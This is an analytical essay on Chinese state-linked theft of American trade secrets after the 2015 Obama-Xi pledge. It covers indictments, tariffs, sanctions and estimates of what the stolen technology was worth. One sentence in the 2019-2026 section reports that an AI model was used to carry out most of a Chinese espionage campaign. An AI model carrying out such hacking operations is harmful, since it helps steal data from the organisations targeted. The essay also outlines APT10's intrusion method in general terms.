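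The hackers also changed targets. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, found that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in the first seven months of 2016, Segal reports. One of its researchers told Reuters that a group called Mirage seemed to have stopped attacking American energy companies and was going after Russian officials and diplomats. CrowdStrike saw Chinese hackers target Mongolia's mining industry and Indian political groups. FireEye described a group that stopped breaking into American organisations after 2014 but continued in Taiwan, India and Japan, often through hijacked American servers.

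FireEye recorded no compromises in Russia, so its graph could not show a move there. But Kaspersky's researcher dated the surge in hacking of Russian targets to late 2015, more than a year after the decline began. Some hackers may have turned to Russia because someone had told them to leave American companies alone, or because Beijing wanted more military intelligence. The new targets therefore don't show why they stopped hacking American companies.

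Most of the evidence for a handover to the MSS also dates from later. In early 2016 CrowdStrike reported that China's civilian agencies were targeting foreign healthcare and technology firms for economic purposes, according to The Christian Science Monitor. Mozur and Buckley write in *China's spies for hire* that Xi transferred responsibility for hacking from the army to the MSS after a series of sloppy attacks. But if the MSS had taken over the army's work at the same scale, FireEye should have seen about as many compromises as before. It saw fewer, so the MSS must have been doing less, hiding better, or working where FireEye had no customers.

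Scott Harold of RAND, an American research organisation, told *The Cipher Brief* that many observers suspected a "shift in tactics that is probably temporary". *The Strategist* described the threat as "transformed, not diminished". Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict at Columbia University, still welcomed the change. He told *MIT Technology Review* that a service that chooses its targets carefully and shares the results is "much less escalatory" than a crowd of uncoordinated hackers.

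### Do indictments deter?

John Carlin, who had overseen the 2014 case at the Justice Department, credited the decline to an "all-tools" approach that combined charges, sanctions and diplomacy, which he called a giant "No trespassing" sign. The decline did begin within months of the first charges, but Carlin was defending his own policy, and his explanation does not account for the MSS's continued hacking.

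James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, agreed with him at first. In November 2015 he called the effect of the indictments in China "amazing" and said it went beyond anything the Americans could have expected. A year later he told MIT Technology Review that China was keeping the agreement because it was "trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption". He also said in WNYC's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don't They Deter Cyberattacks?* that "the Chinese hate the indictments". These views are compatible if the indictment embarrassed Xi and gave him another reason to do what he already wanted.

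Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, accepted that FireEye had found a real drop in hacking, though he had been sceptical of the pledge. He suggested that the drop came about because Mandiant and American prosecutors had shown Xi what parts of his own army were doing. He called this cooperation rather than coercion, since exposure served Xi's interests too. He did not think the United States had frightened China, because the costs it had imposed or threatened were not large. Carlin had made a similar point at Harvard in December 2015, saying that perhaps not everyone in the Chinese government had known about the hacking, or considered its consequences, until the Americans exposed it.

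By the end of 2018 Goldsmith was much harsher. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, he and Williams (2018) judged that the strategy of indicting Chinese hackers "appears to be a magnificent failure". They argued that charges embarrass a few hackers and stop them from travelling, while China gains untold billions of dollars from the theft. Chinese hackers had continued to steal commercial secrets after 2015. Goldsmith and Williams thought the apparent slowdown came mostly from better concealment and from Xi's campaign against unauthorised hacking. They added that publicising crimes without punishing them could invite more, by showing other countries that the United States was defenceless.

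Goldsmith and Williams were right that the indictments did not stop the theft. But continued theft does not show that the first indictment had no effect, just as continued burglary does not show that prison deters nobody. And if American exposure of the hacking helped Xi to clean up his army, as Goldsmith had argued in 2016, the clean-up may be how the indictment worked rather than a rival explanation. Goldsmith and Williams could answer that helping Xi to build a more disciplined force of hackers is not deterrence, and may not have been in America's interest.

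*What's the Point of Charging Foreign State-Linked Hackers?* (Hinck and Maurer, 2019) counts 24 American cases since 2013, with charges against 93 foreigners for hacking or online influence operations on behalf of states. Hinck and Maurer doubt that charges do a government enough harm to make it stop, but they think a freelancer who likes to travel may decide that state work is not worth the risk, because the United States has extradition treaties with more than 100 countries. The United States can also use charges to identify attackers publicly and to help justify later sanctions. Hinck and Maurer admit that it is hard to know whether individual hackers have given up, since nobody has followed most of them closely.

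They also expect each new indictment to have less effect, because governments get used to them. This may be why the 2014 charges could disrupt the PLA but later ones apparently did not disrupt the MSS. The first indictment revealed how much American investigators could see, and it targeted an institution Xi was already trying to bring under control. Later charges had neither advantage. One analyst quoted in Axios' *DOJ indicts 2 Chinese agents for hacking U.S. organizations* (2018) said that an indictment "might pause operations, but probably won't stop them".

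### How the causes could have worked together

Segal concludes that outside pressure and reform inside China both contributed, and most of the evidence fits that view. The most likely sequence begins with Mandiant's report and the indictment, which exposed careless and partly unauthorised hacking by the army at a time when Xi wanted more control over his officers. The army began to withdraw from commercial theft in 2014. By the summer of 2015, China had less to give up by promising to stop than it had two years earlier, and the threat of sanctions gave Xi a reason to make the promise in public. The army's reorganisation then made the change more permanent.

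The pledge played a modest part in the decline but did not start it, and the army might well have stayed out of commercial theft without it. The pledge may have restrained the MSS somewhat, or made officials hesitate to request stolen designs while the two governments were holding regular talks. Christopher Porter of FireEye told Politico reporter Geller that the agreement "definitely worked" but that it set a narrow norm that Beijing kept working around. The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* suggests that the word "knowingly" in the pledge may have encouraged China to do this by using hackers whose work it could more easily deny.

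How the hacking might resume also depends on whether the pledge or the army reforms curbed it. If China was holding back because of a bargain with Washington, it could resume the theft when it felt that the Americans had cheated or pressed it too hard, a danger that The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work?* raises. If the army had stopped for its own reasons, a quarrel with Washington would give it little reason to start again, and any revival would have to come from the MSS and its contractors.

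## How did the theft return?

About three months after Xi's pledge, hackers at a small company in Guangzhou began copying trade secrets from an American firm. They continued until March 2016, but the United States did not announce charges until November 2017. Delays like this make it hard to date the return of commercial cyber-espionage. Much of the public evidence comes from indictments, and some that prosecutors unsealed in late 2018 covered intrusions that had ended before the pledge.

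### A security firm in Guangzhou

The American firm was Trimble, which was developing satellite-navigation technology to make location data on mobile devices more accurate. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Three Chinese Hackers Who Work At Internet Security Firm*, Wu Yingzhuo broke into Trimble's network in January 2016 and stole business documents and technical data. Wu was a founder of Boyusec, which presented itself as an internet security company. Between December 2015 and March 2016, he and his colleagues took at least 275 megabytes of data, including hundreds of files that prosecutors said would have helped a competitor make a similar product without spending millions of dollars on research.

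The same indictment covers two other victims. In 2015 the hackers stole about 407 gigabytes from the German engineering company Siemens, roughly 1,500 times as much as they took from Trimble. Prosecutors gave only the year, so this theft may have come before or after the pledge. The other victim was the financial analysis firm Moody's Analytics, where around 2011 the hackers set up a rule that forwarded them every email a prominent employee wrote or received. One of them was still reading the messages in 2014.

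Of the three thefts, only the one from Trimble clearly came after the pledge, and it looks commercial. But China broke its promise only if the government carried out the theft or knowingly supported it, and prosecutors did not allege that. They charged ordinary theft of trade secrets, whereas the 2014 indictment had included economic espionage, which requires an intended benefit to a foreign government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of APT 3 threat actors* (2017) notes that Boyusec is nevertheless believed to work for the MSS. Botek's *Wu Yingzhuo, Dong Hao and Xia Lei indictment (2017)* cites two investigations that made this connection in May 2017, the month the alleged conspiracy ended. Boyusec disbanded soon after the charges, and its hackers remained at large.

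Goldsmith and Williams recount that the Americans had asked the Chinese government for help with the case and received "no meaningful response". China had promised in 2015 to answer such requests promptly, so it broke at least the spirit of that promise. This doesn't prove that the government supported the theft, because the request may have reached Beijing after the hackers had finished with Trimble.

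### The jet engine

On 30 October 2018 the United States announced charges in a case with a much clearer government role. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* describes how two MSS officers in Jiangsu province and a team of hackers tried to steal the technology for an airliner's turbofan engine. A French manufacturer and an American company were developing the engine together, while a Chinese state-owned company was working on a comparable one.

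The officers had help from inside the French company's office in Suzhou. In January 2014 an employee there, Tian Xi, infected a company computer with malware that an MSS officer had given him. A month later foreign police told the company about malware on its systems. Its head of IT and security in Suzhou, Gu Gen, was also working for the MSS and passed on the warning. That same day the hackers had someone delete the internet domain that could have exposed them.

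The team also broke into companies that made parts for the engine. At Capstone Turbine, a Los Angeles manufacturer, it stole data and turned the company's website into a "watering hole", a site that infects its visitors' computers. One of the hackers gave some of the team's malware to a friend, who used it against a San Diego technology company for his own purposes.

The government's role and the commercial purpose are both fairly clear in this case, but the hacking ended too early to violate the agreement. The intrusions ran from January 2010 to May 2015, when a supplier in Oregon found the malware and removed it. The case is good evidence that the MSS was stealing for industry while the army was pulling back. It cannot show that the MSS continued after September 2015. John Demers, an assistant attorney general, presented it as the third case since September 2018 against the same provincial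 bureau and people working for it, but the dates of the charges do not show when the hacking took place.

### How APT10 reached many companies through one

The strongest evidence of state-linked hacking after the pledge came on 20 December 2018, when prosecutors charged Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, two members of the group APT10. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Hackers Associated With The Ministry Of State Security Charged*, they worked for the company Huaying Haitai and acted in association with the Tianjin bureau of the Ministry of State Security.

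From at least 2014 the group attacked managed service providers, firms that run other companies' computers remotely. A provider needs administrator passwords for its clients' systems to install updates and repair faults. Anyone who steals those passwords can get into those systems too.

First, the hackers broke into a provider and installed malware disguised as part of the operating system. The malware let them watch the computers and collect passwords.

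Next, the hackers used the administrators' passwords to connect to other computers at the provider and then to its clients. A client would have had trouble noticing because the logins looked like those of its IT contractor, which was supposed to have access.

Finally, they packed the files they wanted into encrypted archives, which they moved to the provider or to another of its clients, and from there to their own computers. A victim who checked where its data had gone might therefore have seen only a transfer to a company it trusted.

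A hacker who breaks into a provider serving 50 companies may have to get past only one set of defences instead of 50. APT10 used a single provider with offices in New York to reach clients in 11 lines of business, from packaging to mining. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls the whole campaign Operation Cloud Hopper. The campaign's victims were in at least 12 countries and included a global bank, a biotechnology company, a car-parts supplier and a drilling company.

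The method also makes it harder to count break-ins. A security firm that protects the clients but not the provider could miss the original intrusion. This may account for some of the fall in visible Chinese hacking after 2014, though American intelligence agencies, which can see more than any one security firm, also thought the volume had dropped.

It was also risky for the hackers, because one investigation could expose thefts in many countries at once. After the American charges, at least 13 other governments issued statements of support or concern, according to Bund (2020), in *Evolutions in the U.S. Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. The campaign had hit at least six of those governments' countries.

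Prosecutors said APT10's hacking continued into 2018, so some of it came after the pledge. But they did not date the thefts from individual clients or name a Chinese company that received the files. Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, said the hackers gave "China's intelligence service access to sensitive business information". The claim that the service passed this information on to competitors is an inference. The inference is strong for packaging and car parts, which have little intelligence value, and weaker for banks and telecoms companies. APT10 also stole the personal details of more than 100,000 US Navy personnel, which is security espionage.

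| Case | Intrusions | Charges made public | State link alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | 2011–2014 | November 2017 | None |
| Siemens | 2014–2015 | November 2017 | None |
| Trimble | December 2015 – March 2016 | November 2017 | None |
| Jet engine | January 2010 – May 2015 | October 2018 | MSS officers in Jiangsu |
| APT10 | 2006–2018 | December 2018 | MSS bureau in Tianjin |
| Hainan group | 2011–2018 | July 2021 | Three MSS officers in Hainan |

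The last case comes closest to showing a violation. Marañon (2021) reports in *Justice Department Charges Four Chinese Nationals Working for Global Intrusion Campaign* that the charges included conspiracy to commit economic espionage, and that three of the four defendants were allegedly active MSS officers. The defendants were accused of hacking companies, universities and governments in the United States and eleven other countries until 2018, almost three years after the pledge.

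### Tariffs on everyone

In October 2017, Attorney General Jeff Sessions and the acting secretary of homeland security, Elaine Duke, renewed the pledge with their Chinese counterparts at a new round of talks, Bund writes. By then the US Trade Representative, the official in charge of trade negotiations, was investigating China under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows the United States to retaliate against unfair trade practices.

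The investigation's report, published on 22 March 2018, found that China "conducts and supports" break-ins at American companies and theft of their trade secrets, according to a passage the State Department quoted to Inside Cybersecurity. It also found that intrusions "in line with Chinese industrial policy goals" were continuing. Asia Times reported that the investigators condemned three other practices besides hacking: pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology, unfair licensing rules and the systematic purchase of technology firms. According to the law firm King & Spalding, the report estimated that China's practices caused at least $50 billion of harm a year, a figure that is not specific to hacking.

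The State Department said it was "closely monitoring" China's adherence to the pledge and repeated the trade report's finding, but would not comment on the specific allegations.

Donald Trump responded with tariffs. By September 2018 they covered $50 billion of Chinese goods a year, and he was about to add another $200 billion. He had threatened tariffs on another $267 billion of goods, according to the South China Morning Post's *US considers plan to ‘seize or freeze’ assets of Chinese caught stealing*. Together, these amounts would have exceeded the value of everything the United States imported from China in 2017.

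A tariff is a poor punishment for hacking because it charges Chinese manufacturers the same whether or not they built their products from stolen files, and none would pay less if they behaved better. John Neuffer, who led the American semiconductor industry's trade association, complained that the tariffs did "little to address the semiconductor industry's real problems with China, especially IP theft".

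Goldsmith and Williams present the case for the tariffs. Technology theft was one of the stated reasons for them, so the trade war could count as a far heavier penalty for it than charging a few hackers. But Trump kept talking about the trade deficit, and he also demanded changes to Chinese industrial policy and market access. Chinese leaders could not tell how much relief they would get for ending the hacking alone. It was also unclear what they could offer, since Xi had already promised in 2015 to stop.

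### Why the sanctions stayed in the drawer

Some officials wanted a more precise response. In September 2018 the administration was considering using the order that Obama had signed in April 2015 to sanction Chinese companies caught stealing by hacking. Three people familiar with the discussions told the South China Morning Post that the trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, supported the idea. The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, whose department would have to impose the sanctions, was reportedly blocking it.

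Andrew Grotto, who had helped to draft the order, said the government had seldom used it because officials needed evidence that hackers had a commercial motive and were not simply spying. The drafters had wanted this requirement so that nobody could accuse the United States of using the sanctions as economic warfare. Grotto said he would support using them against a state-owned company if the evidence was there.

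Lawfare reported that in December the administration was planning to indict MSS hackers, release secret intelligence about Chinese hacking and possibly impose sanctions. The APT10 indictment followed within weeks, but without sanctions. According to a Washington Post report cited by Goldsmith and Williams, the administration had considered penalties for Chinese organisations involved in the hacking, but Mnuchin blocked them because he feared they would harm the trade talks. Trump and Xi had just agreed to negotiate for 90 days.

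The government probably had enough proof to impose the sanctions this time, since the plan targeted those involved in the hacking itself, not companies that had profited from it, and prosecutors had just named the company that employed Zhu and Zhang. The reported objection was about timing and trade. Goldsmith and Williams allow that the administration may have withheld the sanctions as a bargaining chip. They also point out that China could have punished American multinationals that depended on its market, which was a reasonable fear in 2015 too.

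The Pentagon had meanwhile announced that it would "disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source". This could mean breaking into Chinese hackers' systems before they attack. No public evidence shows whether the United States did this to thieves of trade secrets, or whether it worked.

### From 2019 to 2026

In February 2020 prosecutors charged four members of the PLA with breaking into Equifax, a credit-reporting company, in 2017. Bund describes how the intruders sent their traffic through about 34 servers in nearly 20 countries and wiped log files every day. They allegedly took proprietary business information and the personal data of a vast number of people. The personal data is more useful to spies than to a rival credit bureau, so the case is weak evidence that the PLA had gone back to commercial theft.

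Li Xiaoyu and Dong Jiazhi were charged in July 2020 with breaking into hundreds of companies, governments and organisations and stealing terabytes of data. According to the indictment, as described by the homeland security news site HSToday, they worked sometimes for their own profit and sometimes for the MSS or other agencies, and they also targeted dissidents and human rights activists. *It's getting harder to tell state-sponsored hackers and cybercriminals apart* (Hackett, 2020) took the case as a sign of how blurred the line between the two had become.

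Software makers became more attractive targets for the same reason service providers did. The Microsoft Exchange intrusions of 2021, for example, relied on flaws in one product. The White House established who was responsible for them, but not how many victims lost trade secrets or who received those secrets.

In March 2025 the United States announced charges against Yin KeCheng, the freelancer who had hoped to buy a car with the proceeds of stolen military data, and his associate Zhou Shuai. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, says the two regularly worked together to steal valuable data from defence companies and sell it. *Silk Typhoon Hackers Indicted* (Schneier, 2025) includes an account of hackers in these cases choosing their own targets and selling what they stole to government clients. Whether such sales break the pledge depends on how much the clients knew and what they wanted the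 data for.

A revival would make most sense in semiconductors. Bund argued in 2020 that American restrictions on selling components to Chinese technology firms would probably increase espionage, because China needed to build its own supply chain and had less American trade left to lose. The argument is persuasive, but it cannot yet be tested properly against the public record. Prosecutors took about 20 months to announce charges in the Trimble case, and they announced charges over the jet-engine intrusions almost nine years after the first one. With delays that long, some thefts committed in 2026 would not become public until the 2030s, so a shortage of recent indictments is weak evidence that theft is rare.

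Hacking may also have become cheaper. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) recounts that in late 2025 Anthropic found evidence that China had used the company's AI model to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of an espionage campaign. If software does most of the work, a team can attack more companies for the same money, including some whose secrets were not worth the effort before.

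The Chinese operations that most alarmed Washington in these years were spying and preparation for sabotage. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, hackers spied on telecoms companies in the United States and elsewhere, and reportedly reached the phones of Trump and his vice president, JD Vance. American officials also accused Chinese hackers of preparing to sabotage power, water and transport systems. The 2015 pledge does not forbid either kind of operation, because neither is theft for commercial advantage.

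### Has anyone faced sanctions for commercial theft?

According to Goldsmith and Williams, by the end of 2018 the United States had used its cyber sanctions in connection with Iran, North Korea and Russia, but never in response to China's commercial theft. Since then, there has been no well-known case of a Chinese company being punished for using hacked secrets to compete.

The Treasury sanctioned Yin in January 2025 and Zhou that March. According to FDD, it was responding to a breach of the Treasury itself. In that breach, an act of security espionage, the hackers got in through a government contractor in late 2024, much as APT10 had used service providers. They penetrated at least 400 of the department's computers and stole more than 3,000 files, according to an internal report described in Schneier's post.

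Congress had meanwhile passed a law meant for commercial cases, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect in January 2023. It requires sanctions on foreigners who commit "significant" thefts of American trade secrets. According to IIPLA, an association of intellectual-property lawyers, it also covers those who knowingly benefit from such thefts. The government did not use the law in its first 22 months, according to *US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Could Be Imminent* (Nunnenkamp, Rymland-Kelly and Cinelli, 2024), or in the 15 months after that.

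The first sanctions under the law, on 24 February 2026, targeted one person and two organisations connected with the trade in hacking tools (Reuters, 2026). The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) identifies the main target as Operation Zero, a Russian company that sells ways of exploiting unpatched software flaws. Peter Williams, an Australian, had stolen eight of these from the American defence contractor that employed him. They were trade secrets, but the case had nothing to do with Chinese industry. An insider took them, and the broker's advertised customers included the Russian government.

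The United States still put trade with China ahead of punishing its hacking. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Washington had halted plans to sanction the MSS over Salt Typhoon, to protect a truce reached with China on 30 October (reported in Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025)). Under the truce, the United States held off on tariffs of 100 per cent and China held off on requiring licences for exports of rare earths, minerals that many high-tech products need. The sanctions were planned in response to spying that the pledge allows, but Washington halted them for the same reason that reportedly moved Mnuchin seven years earlier.

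### Broken, outgrown or never kept?

In 2018, as the trade war escalated, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies still thought the 2015 deal had largely worked. "Most people think it's holding," he told Inside Cybersecurity (*CSIS' Lewis*), though he feared the trade war might destroy it. He was watching the PLA for signs that the deal was breaking, and the PLA had largely stopped stealing for companies, while the MSS and its contractors had not. This helps explain why he disagreed so sharply with Goldsmith and Williams, who wrote that December that the theft "never came close to ceasing".

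Some of Goldsmith and Williams's evidence is weaker than the rest. They count the hacking of the Marriott hotel chain, which exposed millions of guests' passport numbers, among the incidents that continued after the pledge. Passport numbers help an intelligence service follow people but are of little use to a rival hotel. The same goes for the data on nearly 80 million customers that hackers stole from the health insurer Anthem in 2015, a case Maurer and Hinck (2019) discuss. Trimble and APT10 are better examples of commercial theft.

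A 2020 Brookings commentary by one of the same two writers went further, saying that media and government reports suggested the theft had not meaningfully diminished. That is hard to reconcile with the judgment of American counterintelligence officials in 2018 that Chinese activity was still below its level before the pledge. Goldsmith and Williams reported that the theft had gone "full throttle" again during 2018, although they could not say whether China was stealing more or the Americans were detecting more of it.

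Bund calls the lull a "temporary reprieve" from hacking by the army, after which operations resumed under the MSS. On this view the promise held at first and later lapsed. Worsening relations could explain the timing, since tariffs and export controls gave Beijing less reason to please Washington, but they cannot explain the early cases. Hackers were taking files from Trimble's network while the two governments were still setting up their hotline, two years before the first tariffs, and APT10's campaign against service providers began before the pledge and continued through it.

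China might also have kept to its own reading of the pledge by treating important industries as matters of national security. This is plausible for defence contractors, and perhaps for navigation technology, but much less so for the packaging and mining companies that APT10 reached. Most likely, the MSS never fully gave up commercial theft, so China broke the promise from early on, though on a smaller scale than before. To prove this, the Americans would have to show who received the files.

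## What did the stolen technology add up to?

Even if the Americans could show who received the files, they would still have to work out what the files were worth. The best-known answer came from Keith Alexander, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. In July 2012 he called the theft "the greatest transfer of wealth in history". He cited estimates from two companies that sell security software. Symantec estimated that stolen intellectual property cost American companies $250 billion a year, and McAfee estimated that cybercrime cost the world $1 trillion.

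Alexander had also said in 2010 that American intellectual property was worth about $5 trillion and that hackers stole about $300 billion of it a year, according to Conversable Economist's *U.S. Intellectual Property and China* (2013). emptywheel's *Study Shows Cybertheft Really Isn’t the Greatest Transfer of Wealth in History* asked whether hacking had really moved more wealth than colonisation or slavery, and reported a later study that put the cost at $25 billion to $100 billion.

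### How to get to $600 billion

The most widely quoted estimates come from the Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by a former director of national intelligence and a former ambassador to China. In its first report, the IP Commission (2013) said that annual losses were probably comparable to American exports to Asia, which were over $300 billion. This was a rough comparison rather than a calculation, and the commission admitted that the exact figure was "unknowable".

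The studies it had reviewed measured very different things. One put world trade in counterfeit and pirated goods at up to $200 billion. Another, by the US International Trade Commission, estimated that Chinese infringement had cost American firms $48.2 billion in 2009, mostly in lost sales. Because many firms could not calculate their losses, that estimate had a range of $14.2 billion to $90.5 billion.

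Four years later the IP Commission (2017) estimated the annual cost at between $225 billion and $600 billion. Its published components roughly reproduce both ends of the range:

| Component | Calculation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | A fifth of $143–203 billion, on the assumption that the other buyers would not have bought the real thing | $29 billion | $41 billion |
| Pirated software | 0.1% of US GDP | $18 billion | $18 billion |
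| Stolen trade secrets | 1–3% of US GDP | $180 billion | $540 billion |
| Total | | $227 billion | $599 billion |

Trade secrets make up about four-fifths of the low total and nine-tenths of the high one, but the 1 to 3 per cent range does not come from a count of stolen secrets. China IPR's *The 600 Billion Dollar China IP Echo Chamber* (2019) quotes the economist Stephen Roach, who objected that the percentages came from "dubious 'proxy modeling'" based on drug trafficking, corruption, fraud at work and illicit money flows.

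The percentages also cover all theft of trade secrets, including by dishonest employees with no link to China, but politicians in Washington repeated the total as the cost of Chinese theft. Some analysts attributed as much as 87 per cent of the world's intellectual property theft to China, because 87 per cent of the counterfeits that American customs officers seized came from there. The officers most often seized clothes, watches and shoes, so the seizures are weak evidence of who steals technology such as engine designs.

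Mark Cohen, who wrote the China IPR article, once used such figures himself. As the intellectual-property attaché at the American embassy in Beijing, he cited a loss of $250 billion and 750,000 jobs to argue that he needed a higher diplomatic rank to handle a problem that large with no staff. The $250 billion figure may go back to a 1993 magazine article. Cohen still thinks the harm is real, and he points out that most estimates leave out the licence fees that Chinese manufacturers should have paid.

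### Loss, gain and the value of the files

Alexander's word "transfer" implies that China gains whatever the United States loses. But a company whose designs are copied still has them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American firm spends $100 million developing a valve and hackers copy all the files. Three different quantities could describe the theft:

- The files are worth $100 million, if their value is what it cost to produce them.
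- The thief gains $20 million, because the Chinese company that gets the files still has to spend $80 million learning to make the valve.
- The victim loses $50 million in profit when the copy reaches the market, partly because competition forces it to cut its prices. Its customers keep some of that money.

Neither Alexander's $300 billion figure nor the commission's estimate measures how much stronger Chinese industry became. Alexander's figure was a value of stolen files, and the commission was trying to estimate what victims lost. Files valued at $100 million would still count for that amount in a figure like Alexander's if nobody in China ever opened them, even though China would gain nothing and the victim would lose nothing.

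Kao and Tadepalli (2025), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, tried to measure the loss and the gain separately. They collected 164 publicly known attempts by hackers and insiders to steal business secrets, mostly from American firms. China was the suspected beneficiary in 129 of them. They then compared the victims listed on stock markets with other companies in the same narrow industry.

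Within five years of a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were roughly 40 per cent lower than expected from the comparison. Failed attempts had no such effect, which makes it less likely that thieves happened to choose companies that were about to decline. Over ten years, American exports in the targeted industries fell by 60 per cent, but Chinese exports in those industries did not rise on net.

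These losses are surprisingly large, and they come from cases serious enough to become public. More than half of the victims were among the three largest listed firms in their industry, so they had more to lose than most. The finding on China is less certain, because Chinese exports rose in industries where attempted theft had failed, which suggests that something else was also affecting exports. Kao and Tadepalli could rarely identify the companies that received the secrets.

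Their method also cannot show whether a tenth theft from a company does more damage than the first, because they counted only the first theft from each company.

### What East Germany got from its spies

How much a recipient gains from stolen information depends on its absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and organisation it needs to turn that information into working technology. A drawing of a turbine blade shows its shape but may not show how to cast the metal without hidden flaws, which engineers learn partly from many failed attempts. Other stolen information, such as a price list, is useful to anyone who can read it.

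The best evidence on absorptive capacity comes from the Cold War. The Stasi, East Germany's security ministry, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall, and Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to study almost the whole flow of stolen technology into East Germany. The database lists 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Stasi staff had tagged each item with keywords, which Glitz and Meyersson used to assign 151,627 items to 16 industries.

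For each industry they calculated the gap between West and East German productivity, meaning the output that the number of workers and the amount of capital do not explain. They measured it as the logarithm of the West-to-East ratio. Then they tested whether the gap narrowed more over three years if the Stasi had received more information about that industry in the previous three. In simplified form, their equation is:

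change in gap = ρ × (items received ÷ industry output) + η × (West–East difference in patenting) − θ × (gap at the start) + industry and year effects

A negative ρ means that espionage helped the East catch up. The 2017 version of the study estimated ρ at −0.049. The amount of information typically varied by about 1.4 items per million euros of output, so an industry with that much more information closed the gap by about 7 per cent (1.4 × 0.049) in three years.

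The Stasi may have sent its spies to industries that were going to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson looked at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting, perhaps because they had retired or lost their jobs. These losses of information probably had little to do with East German planning, and the estimated effect of espionage based on them was even larger. They also found no similar effect on the productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other countries that did not receive the secrets.

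*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to the West would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) puts the gain at about 10 billion euros a year. An earlier version of Glitz and Meyersson's paper, from 2017, found an effect less than half as large, so the size of the benefit is less certain than its existence. East Germany still did not catch up, and by the 2017 figures, West German industry was almost three times as productive in 1989.

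The victims apparently lost little, since the espionage had no measurable effect on West German productivity growth. This is probably because the two countries' companies mostly sold in separate markets. Kao and Tadepalli found the reverse, with heavy losses for the victims and no clear gain for China. Together, the two studies suggest that a victim's losses are a poor estimate of a thief's gains.

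### A few good secrets

Most of what the Stasi collected made no detectable difference. From 1980 its staff graded many of the items, and they rated only 2.8 per cent of these "very valuable". Those items had by far the largest effect on productivity. The staff graded the great majority "valuable" or "average", and these had no clear effect. But the few items with low grades did seem to raise productivity, so either the grades or the estimates are imperfect.

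This counts against the idea that thousands of minor secrets add up to a major advantage through quantity alone. But a spy agency may have to collect thousands of documents to find the few that matter, and the victim can't tell in advance which those are.

Stolen technology also helped more where East German industry was already close to the West. In the closest quarter of cases, each item narrowed the gap about twelve times as much as in the furthest quarter, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. East German engineers could presumably make better use of a Western process if they already ran a similar one.

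About two-thirds of the classified items concerned computers and electronics, yet the West's lead in that industry grew. West German productivity was 376 per cent higher than East Germany's in 1972 and 416 per cent higher in 1989. By the 2017 estimate, the lead would have reached 562 per cent without espionage. In 1986 the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, a state optics company, formally applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. They began to arrive in 1988, about two years before East Germany ceased to exist.

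Espionage also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Patents are an imperfect measure, since a company might hesitate to patent work based on stolen secrets. But the historian Kristie Macrakis reached a similar conclusion from the Stasi's files. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, Meyersson said that espionage was "a way to keep up" but "not a strategy to become a world leader".

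China differs from East Germany in that it can buy foreign technology, has companies that compete with one another, and has far more engineers. It should therefore get more out of a good secret, but it also has less need to steal what it can buy.

### The case that complex technology resists copying

In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), the political scientist Jon Lindsay doubted that China could make good use of everything its hackers took. He argued that information overload and divisions between Chinese bureaucracies made it harder to absorb stolen technology. Someone has to find the important file among thousands, translate it, understand it and get it to a factory that can use it. Su Bin did part of this work for the men who hacked Boeing.

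*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), a study of military technology by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, argues that weapons have become harder to copy because they are more complex. Before the First World War, Germany quickly matched Britain's new Dreadnought battleship. China has struggled much more to match the American F-22 fighter, although it had hackers and access to a global economy. The Gillis argue that a country now needs a very advanced industry before it can copy such weapons at all, and that much of the knowledge is in the habits of experienced teams rather than in documents.

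Complexity makes a machine much harder to copy. Suppose a copier has a 95 per cent chance of mastering each critical part, and the machine fails if any part does. With 20 parts, the chance of getting them all right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. With 100 parts, it is 0.6 per cent. A more skilled copier, with a 99 per cent chance for each part, would have a 37 per cent chance with 100 parts. Real engineers can try again, so in practice the difficulty causes years of delay more often than outright failure.

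A commentary in The Cipher Brief claims more broadly that "you cannot steal your way to innovation". The KGB had a branch of officers for stealing technology, but the Soviet Union never kept up with the West. The Soviet case is weaker evidence than the Gillis' comparison, since the Soviet economy had many other problems and might have done worse without the theft. A country can also benefit from stolen technology without becoming an innovator. Stolen information helped China develop its weapons, as Robert Work conceded to the senators in 2015, even if they did not equal the American ones.

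### Where copying worked

Many thefts of technology have succeeded. In the sixth century, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China, and the Byzantine Empire built a silk industry that broke the Chinese monopoly. American agents in Britain around 1800 looked for both new machines and skilled workers who could run them, which suggests they understood absorptive capacity long before economists named it. East Germany copied IBM's 360 computer, and by 1973 one state company was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

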